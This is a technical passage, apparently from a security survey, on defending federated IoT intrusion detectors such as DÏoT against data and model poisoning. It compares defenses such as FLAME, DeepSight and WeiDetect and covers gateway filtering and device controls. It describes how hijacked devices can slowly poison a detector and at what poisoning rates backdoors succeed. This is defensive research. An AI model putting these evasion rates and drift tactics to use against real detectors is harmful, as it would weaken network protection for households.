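Detection also depends on how the server groups the updates. In one of Rieger and colleagues' tests, 5 of 25 malicious clients sent random updates, which led the two-group k-means method from the 2020 experiment to accept the updates from the other 20. The random updates did not cause this error in HDBSCAN, a newer method that finds the number of groups from how densely the updates lie and can leave some out as outliers.

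### Clipping, noise and FLAME

A server can also accept every update and limit the effect of each with norm clipping and noise, as in the 2020 experiment. *FLAME* combines both methods with filtering. It distinguishes backdoored models that point in an unusual direction, those that are unusually large, and those that resemble honest models in both direction and size. It places the 2020 attack in the last group and states that no filter is certain to catch every such model, so its filter only has to remove the models that would do the most harm.

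The server first groups the updates by cosine distance with HDBSCAN and removes the outliers. It then clips the rest to the median size of all updates, $S$, and adds noise to the average. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to that median:

$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The operator sets the amount of noise with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, two settings from differential privacy, a method for hiding any one participant's contribution. Smaller values mean more noise. Filtering and clipping have already weakened the backdoor, so the server needs less noise than it would without them.

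### How DeepSight inspects the output layer

Rieger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FLAME and the 2020 experiment, argue that filtering and clipping together put the attacker in a dilemma. Using a lot of poison makes the update easy for the filter to detect and remove, while using little produces a weak backdoor that the honest majority's updates outweigh. If the attacker scaled up a weak update to compensate, clipping would shrink it again.

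Their filter checks whether the training data are concentrated on a few outputs. Each output of the DÏoT model represents one kind of packet. Training on a packet mostly changes the parameters that lead to its output, so the last layer of an update roughly reveals which packets the gateway trained on. A flood repeats a few kinds of packets thousands of times, while ordinary traffic is more varied.

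For each output $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes in its bias $b_i$ and in the weights $w_{ih}$ that lead to it. It then squares the total and divides by the sum over all outputs:

$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{ih}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

Next the server counts the outputs whose $C_i$ exceeds a threshold, which is 1% of the largest value if the model has at least 100 outputs. Because of the squaring, these are the outputs that changed more than a tenth as much as the most changed one. An update looks suspicious if its count is less than half the median count.

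The server does not reject an update on this evidence alone. It also looks for gateways with similar training data, using the values $C_i$, the cosine distances between output biases and a third measure that compares predictions. For the third, the server feeds 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ to the gateway's model $W$ and the previous shared model $G$ and averages the ratio of their predicted probabilities for each output:

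$$\text{DDif}_i = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m} \frac{f_i(s_m; W)}{f_i(s_m; G)}$$

A value of 1.5 means that the gateway's training made packet type $i$ about 50% more likely, regardless of which packets came before it. The server can detect this using random inputs, so it needs no real traffic.

HDBSCAN groups the updates by each measure, and a final grouping combines the results. The server rejects a whole group if at least a third of its updates look suspicious. It can therefore accept an update from an honest gateway with unusually uniform traffic if similar gateways look normal.

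The server then clips the remaining updates to the median size of all updates, including the rejected ones, and averages them. In the last round, the server averages each group separately, including the rejected groups, and sends each gateway its own group's model. Rieger and colleagues reason that any remaining backdoor then stays with clients the attacker already controls. This works less well in a device-only attack, because the clients left with the backdoor are honest gateways in homes with a hijacked device, and they would receive a model that overlooks the malware in their own network.

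### The comparison on intrusion-detection traffic

Rieger and colleagues compared their defense with seven others on IoT traffic. They chose the Netatmo weather station to represent the device types, divided the traffic among 100 simulated gateways, and trained the model for ten clean rounds before the attack. The attacker controlled 25 gateways and could alter their training and scale their updates.

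The table gives results from Rieger and colleagues, who report what share of rejected updates was poisoned and what share of accepted updates was honest. The last two columns convert those shares into numbers of gateways, assuming 25 poisoned and 75 honest ones. Under that assumption, every reported share matches whole numbers of gateways.

| Defense | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Poisoned updates rejected (of 25) | Honest updates rejected (of 75) |
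|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.8% | 82.3% | – | – |
| Ensemble of models | 100% | 93.2% | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 99.2% | 18 | 37 |
| Auror | 100% | 96.6% | 0 | 16 |
| AFA | 100% | 87.4% | 1 | 21 |
| Krum | 100% | 84.0% | 24 | 75 |
| FLGuard (early FLAME) | 0% | 100% | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 25 | 0 |

Krum kept a single update, which was poisoned. Auror, which groups the updates by selected parameters with k-means, rejected updates from 16 honest gateways and none of the poisoned updates. That raised the poisoned share of accepted updates from 25% to 30%. AFA, which rejects models whose direction is unusually close to the average or unusually far from it, made a similar mistake.

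FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption, that honest clients differ and similar updates are the work of one attacker. This suits phone users, who type different things, but the same IoT product sends much the same traffic in every home, so FoolsGold penalized 37 honest gateways. It also caught 18 poisoned gateways, but the remaining seven were enough for a backdoor accuracy of 100%.

The early version of FLAME stopped the backdoor but also excluded 17 honest gateways. Main-task accuracy stayed at 100% in this test, so excluding them did no visible harm to a model that had already trained on clean data. Rieger and colleagues found that excluding honest gateways mattered more when they used the defense from the first round.

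DeepSight made no mistakes here, but its results varied by device. Across 24 listed device types, backdoor accuracy was always 0% and main-task accuracy averaged 96.5%, compared with 97.2% without a defense. Main-task accuracy dropped from 100% to 83.7% for the LiFx light bulb and from 100% to 87.5% for the Google Home speaker. In the same test, the attack failed on three device types even without a defense, including the weather station, where backdoor accuracy reached 100% in the comparison. This suggests that single results can change a good deal between runs.

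The comparison is weak evidence about device-only attacks because half of each poisoned gateway's samples were malicious. Rieger and colleagues define PDR as a share of all samples, so their 50% means one malicious packet for every benign one, which is a PDR of 100% by the 2020 experiment's definition. DÏoT's gateway alarm went off at about 36.7% by the 2020 definition. An honest gateway would have blocked most of this traffic before training on it.

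### Weak poison and the limits of clipping

The tests with less poisoned data are more relevant. When 5% of a poisoned gateway's samples were malicious, DeepSight's filter detected none of the poisoned updates. At both 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of 25. Backdoor accuracy was still 0% at all three rates, which Rieger and colleagues credit to clipping.

The poisoning rate at which the filter starts to fail isn't exact. In an appendix, the filter caught every poisoned update at a 10% rate for three device types. In another test, the rate rose gradually from 5% to 20% across 80 of the 200 clients, and the filter accepted updates from 19 of them, all with very low rates. If the rates were evenly spaced, the cutoff was near 8.6%. Backdoor accuracy again stayed at 0%.

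This does not necessarily contradict the 2020 experiment, in which clipping and mild noise failed to stop the attack, because the two studies hardly tested clipping at the same rates. In 2020, it failed at PDRs of 20% or more, where poisoned data made up at least 16.7% of all samples. At such rates in the DeepSight tests, the filter removes most of the poisoned updates before clipping can affect them.

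When Rieger and colleagues tested clipping without the filter, it failed too. They used very strong poison, with 65% of samples malicious, and trained the model to accept between one and 13 phases of a Mirai infection at once. These are the backdoor accuracies after ten rounds, averaged over nine device types:

| Phases accepted | No defense | Clipping only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
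| 1 | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

When the backdoor covered a single phase of an infection, clipping alone left its accuracy at 87.5%, while the filter alone stopped it completely. With more phases, the malicious traffic is more varied, so there are no longer a few dominant outputs for the filter to detect. But a more complicated backdoor requires larger changes to the model, which clipping shrinks. Hiding a whole infection, from break-in to flooding, is therefore harder than hiding only the scanning.

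In further tests on three device types, clipping alone stopped the attack at low poisoning rates but failed at high ones. Rieger and colleagues report that a strong attack against clipping requires poisoning at least 20% of all samples, which is a PDR of 25%. In 2020, a PDR of 20% was enough. The remaining difference may come from the clipping bound. Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed bound of 2, but honest updates shrink as a model improves, so a fixed bound gradually stops clipping any updates, honest or poisoned. A median bound shrinks with the updates and always clips about half of them.

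The malicious clients in Rieger and colleagues' standard attack also trained differently from an honest gateway with a hijacked camera. They used a tenth of the honest learning rate and a penalty that kept their models inconspicuous, then scaled up the result. Clipping undoes the scaling and leaves a weakly trained backdoor. The honest gateway trains on the poisoned data at the full learning rate and does no scaling, so the 0% result at low rates may not hold for it.

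Clipping may also only delay a backdoor. In the earlier one-parameter calculation, poisoned gateways with a combined weight of 0.25 move the parameter 94% of the way to the attacker's value in ten rounds. If clipping cuts each of their changes to 80% of its original size, they still move it 89% of the way. The measured 0% shows that honest training worked against weak backdoors in these tests, but some related tests lasted only ten to twenty rounds, and a detector in use may retrain for years.

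Nobody appears to have published the most useful test of a device-only attack, which would run honest training at PDRs between 10% and 35% with a working gateway alarm, both with and without each layer of DeepSight.

### Defenses built for poisoned data

Two defenses from 2025 assume an attacker who can change training data but not the training or the update. Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, treat the clients as gateways that collect IoT traffic. The server keeps a validation set of its own and tests every gateway's model on it. The result is an F1 score, $V_i$, which combines missed detections and false alarms in one number. The server then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used to model failures, and calculates

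$$F(V_i) = 1 - e^{-(V_i/\lambda)^{\beta}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the scale and shape of the curve. It keeps a fixed number of models with the highest values of $F$. Since $F$ always rises with $V_i$, these are simply the models with the highest F1 scores. The Weibull curve doesn't affect which gateways the server keeps, so the protection comes from the validation set. The server also rejects the same number of gateways when nobody is attacking.

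In the experiments, 3 of 20 clients were malicious and altered 10% to 50% of their samples of one chosen class. One dataset, CIC-Darknet2020, contains traffic sorted by whether it used Tor or a VPN, two ways of hiding a connection. On this dataset, altering 10% of those samples reduced the share of the class that the model recognized from 76.1% to 3.6% under plain averaging. With WeiDetect, the share was 74.6%, and 67.6% when half the samples were altered. With Krum, it fell to zero once 30% were altered.

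Three clients caused these large effects, but the attackers had advantages that a hijacked camera lacks. They edited stored samples, used the model's gradients in two of the three methods of altering them, and kept only the altered samples that the current shared model got wrong. They needed none of these advantages in a test where they only swapped labels. When they swapped half the labels of one class, WeiDetect still recognized 73.0% of that class, while every other defense in the comparison dropped to zero. On the second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the overall F1 scores of WeiDetect and FLAME were often within half a point of each other. Given Tusar and Sazid's experience with random seeds, gaps that small are weak evidence that one defense is better.

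WeiDetect needs validation data, which seriously limits its use in DÏoT. Rieger and colleagues point out that DÏoT starts training new models automatically as new device types appear, so the server has no test traffic for them, and collecting it from homes would defeat the purpose of federated learning. A provider could record traffic in its own laboratory, but those recordings would expose only backdoors for malware the provider already has.

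Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, avoid validation data by assuming that the first rounds are free of attacks. During those rounds the server compares the last-layer gradients of all clients, forms two groups with k-means and keeps the denser one. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores in that group. In later rounds it accepts a client with similarity score $s_i$ only if

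$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

for a chosen limit $z$. The attackers in the tests could only swap labels. With 50 clients, 5% of them malicious, and five clean rounds on the Tor and VPN data, GShield recognized 79.5% of the attacked class, against 36.2% for FLAME and 36.1% for Krum. With 25% malicious, it recognized 76.8% and the other two less than 1%.

The individual numbers again look unstable. FLAME recognized 36.2% of the class when 5% of clients were malicious but 74.8% when 10% were, although more attackers should make the problem worse. Still, the advantage with 25% of clients malicious is too large to dismiss as instability.

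GShield's assumption of a clean start resembles DÏoT's assumption that new devices are not yet infected. A clean start would be harder to justify after a firmware update, when honest gateways begin sending different model updates that no longer fit the recorded baseline. The server would then have to learn a new baseline when some devices may already be infected.

### How defenses fare against each kind of poisoning

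Most studies test a defense against either data poisoning or model poisoning. Zhang and colleagues tested the same 17 defenses against both, using 15 attacks and two image datasets. Their averages for handwritten digits are below. The middle column shows the model's accuracy when clients send tampered updates (higher is better), and the right column shows the success rate of data poisoning attacks (lower is better).

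| Defense | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success of data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 35.7% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Norm clipping helped considerably against tampered updates but hardly at all against poisoned data. Krum cut the success of data poisoning by more than half, but it did slightly worse than plain averaging against tampered updates, many of which attackers had designed with Krum in mind. A provider worried about hijacked cameras should therefore not choose a defense based on its record against tampered updates.

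FLTrust did best in both columns, but like WeiDetect, it requires the server to have clean data of its own. The server trains a model on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to gateways whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. DeepSight did much worse than in its designers' tests, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that do not adapt to new data.

The right column also covers more than data poisoning alone. Only two of the seven attacks in that group, label flipping and a standard image backdoor, do not alter the training or the update. The other five combine poisoned data with such tampering, so a device that does not train the model could not carry them out.

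### When households differ

In the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also compared giving every client the same mix of digits with giving clients uneven mixes. When clients trained for several passes per round, as in most federated systems, uneven data raised the success of data poisoning from 6.3% to 40.3% against FLAME, from 20.0% to 45.8% against Krum, and from 19.0% to 54.6% against Multi-Krum. Against plain averaging, success fell from 90.9% to 75.7%, so uneven data made the attacks themselves less effective but harder to filter out. FLTrust was one of the few defenses that held up, with attack success falling from 21.0% to 13.8%.

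Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, found the same weakness on IoT traffic. The existing robust averaging rules they tested protected the detector less as the clients' data diverged. Their own method reverses Krum's reasoning. The server first averages all the models. If the poisoning is working, they argue, the average has moved toward the attacker's goal, so the poisoned models should be the closest to it. The server therefore treats models far from the average as clean and gives less weight to models that point in a different direction from the clean ones. If the poison is too weak to move the average, however, the models farthest away may simply belong to unusual households.

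DÏoT's separate model for each device type should help the server detect poisoning. A given smart plug behaves much the same in every home, so honest updates for it should lie closer together than those for a camera or a smart speaker, whose traffic depends more on how people use them. The server can therefore probably detect weaker poisoning for a plug than for a speaker. No published test has compared device types this way using traffic from many real homes. In both DeepSight and the 2020 experiment, the simulated gateways shared recordings from a handful of buildings.

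## What the gateway can filter before training

The aggregation server can reject a gateway's update, but it can't inspect the samples behind it. The gateway is the only party to the training that holds those samples and can identify which device sent each one, so it can discard the traffic from one camera or one bad hour and keep the rest. In a device-only attack the gateway is not compromised, so it will apply whatever filter the operator installs.

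A gateway cannot easily tell which traffic is clean. DÏoT's gateways use the current shared model to decide, so poison that the model misses enters training and changes the filter for the next batch. Because all gateways filter with the same model, poison from some homes can also weaken the filter in a home with no infected device.

### How acceptance drifts over several retrainings

Suppose a smart plug normally sends 100 packets an hour. A simple detector accepts any hour within 20 packets of the average in its training data, and each week the gateway retrains it on the hours it accepted. In some hours, an attacker who controls the plug sends as many packets as the detector currently allows. The table shows the average after each retraining if those hours make up 20% or 60% of the total.

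| Retraining | Average with 20% poisoned hours | Average with 60% poisoned hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 104.0 | 112.0 |
| 2 | 104.8 | 119.2 |
| 3 | 105.0 | 123.5 |
| 4 | 105.0 | 143.5 |
| 5 | 105.0 | 163.5 |

At 20% the attack stalls, because the normal hours pull the average back each week. At 60% the average passes 120 at the third retraining, and the detector begins to reject the plug's normal traffic. The filter then removes the normal hours that had been holding the average back, so the gateway trains only on the attacker's hours and the average rises by 20 every week.

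This detector belongs to a family that Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, analyzed mathematically. A centroid detector accepts a sample if it lies within a fixed radius of the average of the training data. Kloft and Laskov measured the attacker's progress, $D$, as the distance the average has moved toward the attacker's target, in radii. For $i$ malicious samples and a training set that began with $n$ samples, they derived three results:

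- If the detector keeps all its past data, $D \le \ln(1 + i/n)$.
- If it keeps only $n$ samples and the attacker supplies every new one, the attacker can reach $D = i/n$.
- If it keeps only $n$ samples and the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new ones, the expected $D$ never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$.

To move the average by three radii, an attacker would need at least 19 times as much data as the original training set if the detector keeps all past data, but only three times as much if it doesn't. Keeping all past data is therefore much safer, but the detector then adapts very slowly when a device's behavior really changes.

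The third result is more useful for a gateway. The fraction $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of malicious samples divided by the number of benign ones, which is the PDR. For a centroid detector, the PDR is therefore the greatest distance, in radii, that an attacker can expect to move the average. In the plug example, 20% of all hours were malicious, which is a PDR of 25%, and the average moved by a quarter of the radius, or 5 packets.

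Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. Depending on the exploit, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of all training data, or PDRs of roughly 6% to 18%. The calculated limit was accurate in practice. For an exploit with a limit of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These thresholds are not safe limits for other detectors. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so a small shift admitted them. A neural network such as DÏoT's has no comparable guarantee. The limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all harmless samples, which it no longer does in the 60% column of the table.

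Kloft and Laskov suggest controlling the false alarm rate as a protection. If false alarms exceed some rate $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier model and suspends learning. The limit on $D$ then becomes

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 10% of the data poisoned and $\alpha$ at 1%, this is 0.122, compared with 0.111 if no harmless sample is rejected. DÏoT can do the opposite, treating a burst of alarms as a sign of a firmware update and relearning the device's behavior.

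### Gradual poisoning and ANTIDOTE

Researchers had demonstrated gradual poisoning on internet backbone networks before this analysis. Some operators monitor traffic on many links at once with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of links that account for most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats variation along those combinations as normal and raises an alarm if too much of a measurement falls outside them. If an attacker adds fluctuating traffic to one route during training, the detector begins to treat fluctuation on that route as normal.

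In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this on traffic recordings from Abilene, an American research network. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks. A week of extra traffic doubled the miss rate when it raised the volume on the poisoned route by 4%, and increased the miss rate to 24% when it raised the volume by 10%. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% from week to week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

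*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls the slow version a "Boiling Frog" attack. Its detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic after removing the anomalies it had found, the same cycle that DÏoT later used. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares several growth rates for the poisoning. When it grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the poisoning took many weeks but was harder to notice.

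ANTIDOTE, the defense, looks for the combinations of links with the greatest median absolute deviation instead of the greatest variance. For values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ this is

$$\text{median}\,\bigl|x_i - \text{median}(x)\bigr|$$

Medians react much less than means to extreme values. The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and a median of 10. If an attacker adds two values of 40, the mean rises to 18.6 and the median only to 11. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold with a distribution that allows for more large deviations. In Nelson's tests, 10% extra traffic significantly degraded the ordinary detector and affected ANTIDOTE only slightly.

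Nguyen and colleagues, who designed DÏoT, cited ANTIDOTE as an example of the local filtering that could protect their system. ANTIDOTE would need a good deal of adaptation because it works on traffic volumes, which have a median, and the sequences of packet symbols that DÏoT learns from do not.

The underlying problem has outlasted these detectors. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, studies it in neural networks that monitor industrial plants.

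### Voting among small models

A gateway could also use many small models to filter traffic before training, instead of relying on a single model to judge its own training data. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) divided a long recording of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. Every small model then voted on every packet in a second recording. If too many models classified a packet as abnormal, the system removed it before training the final detector. The method assumes that an attack appears in only a few slices, so most of the models never train on it.

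The researchers tested the method on 500 hours of traffic to three web and mailing-list servers, with 100 small models. One of their two detectors, Anagram, detected none of the attacks after learning them from uncleaned training data. When trained on cleaned data, it detected all of them, with false alarms on 0.10% to 0.34% of packets. The other detector, Payl, improved less. On the busiest server, cleaning raised its detection rate from zero to 77% but also its false alarm rate from 0.8% to 6.6%.

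Voting failed when Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. This case matters most for a hijacked device, which can send a little malware traffic every hour for as long as it stays infected.

As a remedy, each site built a model of the traffic it had removed as abnormal and shared that model with the others. If one server had learned an attack as normal but another had caught it, the first could use the second's model to clean its data again. This restored detection to 100%. Subtracting the shared patterns directly from the poisoned model took under half a minute, but false alarms roughly doubled or rose further. Rechecking the training packets one by one kept false alarms at 0.10% to 0.26% but took 11 to 33 minutes.

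Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest site could exploit the sharing of such models by listing ordinary traffic as abnormal. The other sites would then delete that traffic from their models and raise more false alarms. The group's later paper, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, tries to remove the need for a human to tune and update these detectors.

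Voting would be harder to use at home, where models trained on three-hour slices would probably vote against a lot of harmless traffic. The devices in DÏoT's home recordings sent about 970 packets an hour on average, so each slice would contain fewer than 3,000. DÏoT needed up to 25 hours of traffic from the Edimax plugs before false alarms stopped.

### When a home has only one camera

A factory with 20 identical sensors can compare them, and if one starts to behave differently, the other 19 show that the change isn't general. Most homes can't do this for most devices. The DÏoT researchers deliberately collected a wide range of products, yet 16 of their 23 device types contained a single device. Their home recordings covered 14 devices of ten types, so at least six of those types had only one.

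DÏoT's separate models make the problem worse, because the plugs and speakers in the same home can't dilute a single camera's traffic or show whether the camera is behaving normally. The gateway can compare the camera's traffic with its past traffic, but a change may come from a firmware update, a new habit of the owner or malware.

Comparing a camera's traffic with that of the same model in other homes can help distinguish a firmware update from an infection, because an update changes most of the cameras within a short time, while an infection may reach only some. But DÏoT uses federated learning so that households don't have to share records of their devices' traffic, which can show when people are at home and what they do there.

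### Comparing homes without sharing their traffic

DÏoT's service already makes a limited comparison across gateways by counting how many report alarms for a device type. These reports reveal little about a household, but they don't help much against poisoning because successful poisoning raises no alarm.

Gateways could instead report whether they have seen each kind of packet, as defined by DÏoT's packet symbols. Secure aggregation would reveal only how many gateways had seen each kind. The service would send these totals back, and each gateway would privately compare its own traffic with them. Since each home counts at most once toward each total, a camera could not raise a total by sending more packets.

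Suppose 100 homes have the same camera and 25 of the cameras are infected. Most ordinary symbols might appear in 90 homes, and a symbol that only the malware produces would appear in 25. If gateways trained only on symbols seen in at least half the homes, they would discard the malware's symbol. But if only ten owners use the camera's two-way audio, the gateways would also discard the harmless symbol it produces, and those owners would get false alarms whenever they used it.

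If the provider can't run secure aggregation, each gateway can add randomness to its answers. In one standard scheme, a gateway tells the truth with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The server corrects for the false answers, and the standard error of the corrected total for $N$ homes is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}{2p-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, each gateway reports the true answer 73% of the time, and the error for 100 homes is about 10. This is accurate enough to distinguish 90 homes from 25, but not 5 from none. For 10,000 homes the error is about 96, or 1% of the total, so the method suits popular products much better than rare ones.

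Both versions have a more serious weakness with DÏoT because it recognizes malware by the order of packets, not by single symbols. Comparing order requires many more questions, since a device type with 50 symbols has 2,500 possible ordered pairs. Each randomized answer about a household also reveals a little more about it. Cretu and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving representations for the models that sites exchange, but simple hashing would offer little protection here because anyone could hash every possible symbol and look for matches.

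A provider can avoid the privacy problem by buying the missing peers and running one clean device of each type in its own laboratory. For DÏoT, Nguyen and colleagues triggered the main functions of 27 products 20 times each and also recorded periods of light use. This took 165 hours for 33 devices, or about five hours per device, which a large provider could afford. The laboratory recordings would miss much of what people do with a speaker or camera at home, but they could cover most of what a plug or a water sensor does.

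### Controls in the order an operator might add them

The controls below complement one another. The first three change how the gateway selects training data, and the others use information from outside the learned model.

| Control | Stops | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference model | Drift over many retrainings | Poison that the reference already tolerates | Renewal after real changes |
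| Delayed admission | Poison from infections found during the wait | Infections that stay hidden longer | Slower adaptation |
| Limit per device | Floods of samples | Low-rate poison | Less data from busy devices |
| Manufacturer usage description | Traffic the manufacturer did not allow | Misuse of permitted connections | Manufacturers must supply accurate files |
| Remote attestation | Devices with altered software | Some malware in memory, false physical inputs | Suitable hardware in each device |
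| Signed readings | Forgery by other machines | False readings from the device itself | Key management, power and bandwidth |
| Checks on new devices | Attackers who add many devices | Later infection of an approved device | Work for owners and the provider |

### Frozen models and delayed samples

A frozen reference model is a copy saved when the operator had good reason to believe the data were clean. The gateway keeps retraining its working model, but only on samples that the frozen copy accepts. In the plug example, the frozen copy would reject every hour above 120 packets, so the average could never exceed 120, however many hours the attacker controlled.

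A firmware update can make the frozen copy reject legitimate traffic, so the operator has to replace it. This replacement is the riskiest step, because later data would be judged against any poison it contains. The operator should build the new copy from the traffic of laboratory devices running the new firmware, not from data the gateways have collected since the update.

A second model could help decide when behavior has really changed. Malware analysts use such models, called drift detectors, but attackers can target them too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines both evasion and poisoning attacks on these detectors. An operator who adds one should therefore test it separately.

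Freezing alone would not have stopped the 2020 attack, because even a clean model with DÏoT's alarm rule would usually have admitted traffic at a PDR of 20%.

The operator can filter training data more strictly without changing the alarm threshold. That threshold is high, at half the packets in a window, because false alarms annoy people. Leaving a window out of training disturbs no one, so the gateway could do that whenever more than 10% of the packets look anomalous. At a PDR of 20%, about 42 of the 250 packets in a window (17%) are malicious. If the reference model flags most of them as anomalous, the gateway would discard the window. It should discard the whole window rather than just the anomalous packets, because removing packets from a sequence would teach the model an order that never occurred.

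In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a more sensitive way to detect injected traffic, but they did not test it. A rule that filters out windows with more than 25 unusual packets would also remove any harmless windows above that limit. An operator can measure how often this happens before switching the rule on.

With delayed admission, the gateway stores samples for a set period, such as 30 days, before training on them. If a device raises a confirmed alarm in that time, the gateway deletes all samples still waiting from that device. This helps against botnets that eventually attack, because DÏoT usually detects active Mirai traffic in under a second. An attacker who keeps the device quiet for longer than the delay can still poison the model.

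The gateway needs little storage if it keeps only packet symbols. The 14 devices in the DÏoT home recordings produced 2.29 million packets in a week. At two bytes per symbol, 30 days would take about 20 megabytes. The delay is a bigger drawback, because the model trains on traffic from a firmware update a month late unless someone at the service checks the update and releases the samples early.

### Limits per device

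Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset made untargeted data poisoning almost harmless. An honest gateway can also limit each device. Suppose an edge server accepts up to 10,000 samples a day from five sensors of one type. Four of them send 500 samples each, and a hijacked one sends 8,000. The total is within the server's limit, so the hijacked sensor supplies 80% of the training data. A limit of 500 samples per sensor would reduce its share to 20%.

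The limit works only if the server can tell devices apart. A hijacked sensor that poses as ten sensors can send ten times the limit, so the server should tie each device's limit to a cryptographic key or another identity that is hard to copy. It should also set the limit separately for each device type, because a camera normally sends much more than a door sensor.

A volume limit does not stop poison that arrives slowly. Suppose 100 gateways each accept up to 3,000 packets from one weather station in every two-hour training period. In 25 homes the station is hijacked and sends 2,500 ordinary packets and 500 malicious ones, about one malicious packet every 14 seconds. The total is 3,000, so the gateways accept every packet. The PDR is 20% and the PMR is 25%, and the backdoor worked every time at these rates in the 2020 experiment.

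Lowering the limit doesn't reduce the PDR. If the gateways keep a random 1,500 of those packets, about 250 are malicious and 1,250 benign, so the PDR is still 20%. The lower limit halves the poisoned gateways' weight in the average, but an operator who applies it everywhere also halves the weight of many clean gateways. The gateway needs a separate control on the content of each device's contribution, because a volume limit only restricts the amount.

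### Rules from the manufacturer

A manufacturer usage description, or MUD, is a file in which a manufacturer lists the network connections its product needs. The internet standard RFC 8520 defined the format in 2019. It works in four steps:

1. The device gives the network a web address for its file.
2. Software on the network, called a MUD manager, downloads the file.
3. The manager checks the manufacturer's signature on it.
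4. The gateway or another network device enforces the rules.

A file for a smart plug might allow only encrypted connections to the manufacturer's servers. If malware on the plug tried to scan the internet for victims, the gateway would block the packets.

The rules' main advantage against poisoning is that they do not come from the training data, so an attacker can't weaken them by poisoning the model. They also cover destinations, which DÏoT's seven packet characteristics leave out. The DÏoT paper mentions MUD only as a possible way to identify a device's type, but the gateway could also use the MUD file to filter training data. It would have to record samples after applying the rules. If it recorded them before, it could block a scan and still train the model to treat scanning as normal.

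The rules limit where a device can connect but generally not how much it can send, so they do not prevent misuse of a permitted connection. A speaker or a router needs much broader permissions than a plug, and an older product may have no file at all. In the simplest version of the standard, the device announces the address of its file, so malware could announce the address of a more permissive file. A manufacturer can prevent this by putting the address in a certificate that the device can't alter.

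Despite these gaps, a backdoor is less useful to the attacker in a home that enforces MUD, because the gateway would block the malware's scanning even if the detector classified it as normal.

### Attestation and signatures

Remote attestation lets a device prove what software it is running. Protected hardware in the device measures the software and signs the result, which the gateway compares with a list of approved versions. The gateway could refuse to train on samples from a device that fails the check. The DÏoT paper proposes attestation for the gateway, where the extra hardware is easier to justify than in a cheap plug.

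A check made only at startup would find the approved software and miss Mirai, which runs in a device's memory and disappears when the device restarts. Some research designs monitor the path a program takes while it runs, which can reveal an intrusion that leaves the stored software unchanged, but this requires more specialized hardware. Neither method can detect physical interference with a sensor, such as a heater held next to a temperature sensor.

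A sensor can sign each reading with a secret key, and the gateway can verify the signature before storing the reading. This lets the gateway reject readings that a relay or a neighboring device changed on the way. If the signature also covers a counter, an attacker can't replay an old reading as a new one.

A signature proves where a reading came from but not that it is true. Suppose a room is at 21°C and malware on the thermostat submits 35°C for signing. The key is genuine and nobody alters the message afterward, so the gateway correctly accepts the signature on a false reading. The same happens if the software is intact but the sensor is broken.

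Signatures are still useful for tracing samples. If the operator later learns that the thermostat was infected, it can find every reading the thermostat signed. A typical 64-byte signature is much larger than a reading of a few bytes, so a battery-powered sensor would do better to sign readings in batches. Signatures add less in a system like DÏoT, where the samples are network packets that the gateway observes directly. In such a system, the gateway mainly needs a reliable way to tell which device sent a packet.

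### New devices

A gateway can guard against devices that an attacker connects on purpose by keeping each new device out of training until the owner has approved it, the gateway has identified its type and it has passed a trial period. The trial also covers second-hand products, since DÏoT's assumption that devices start clean doesn't apply to them.

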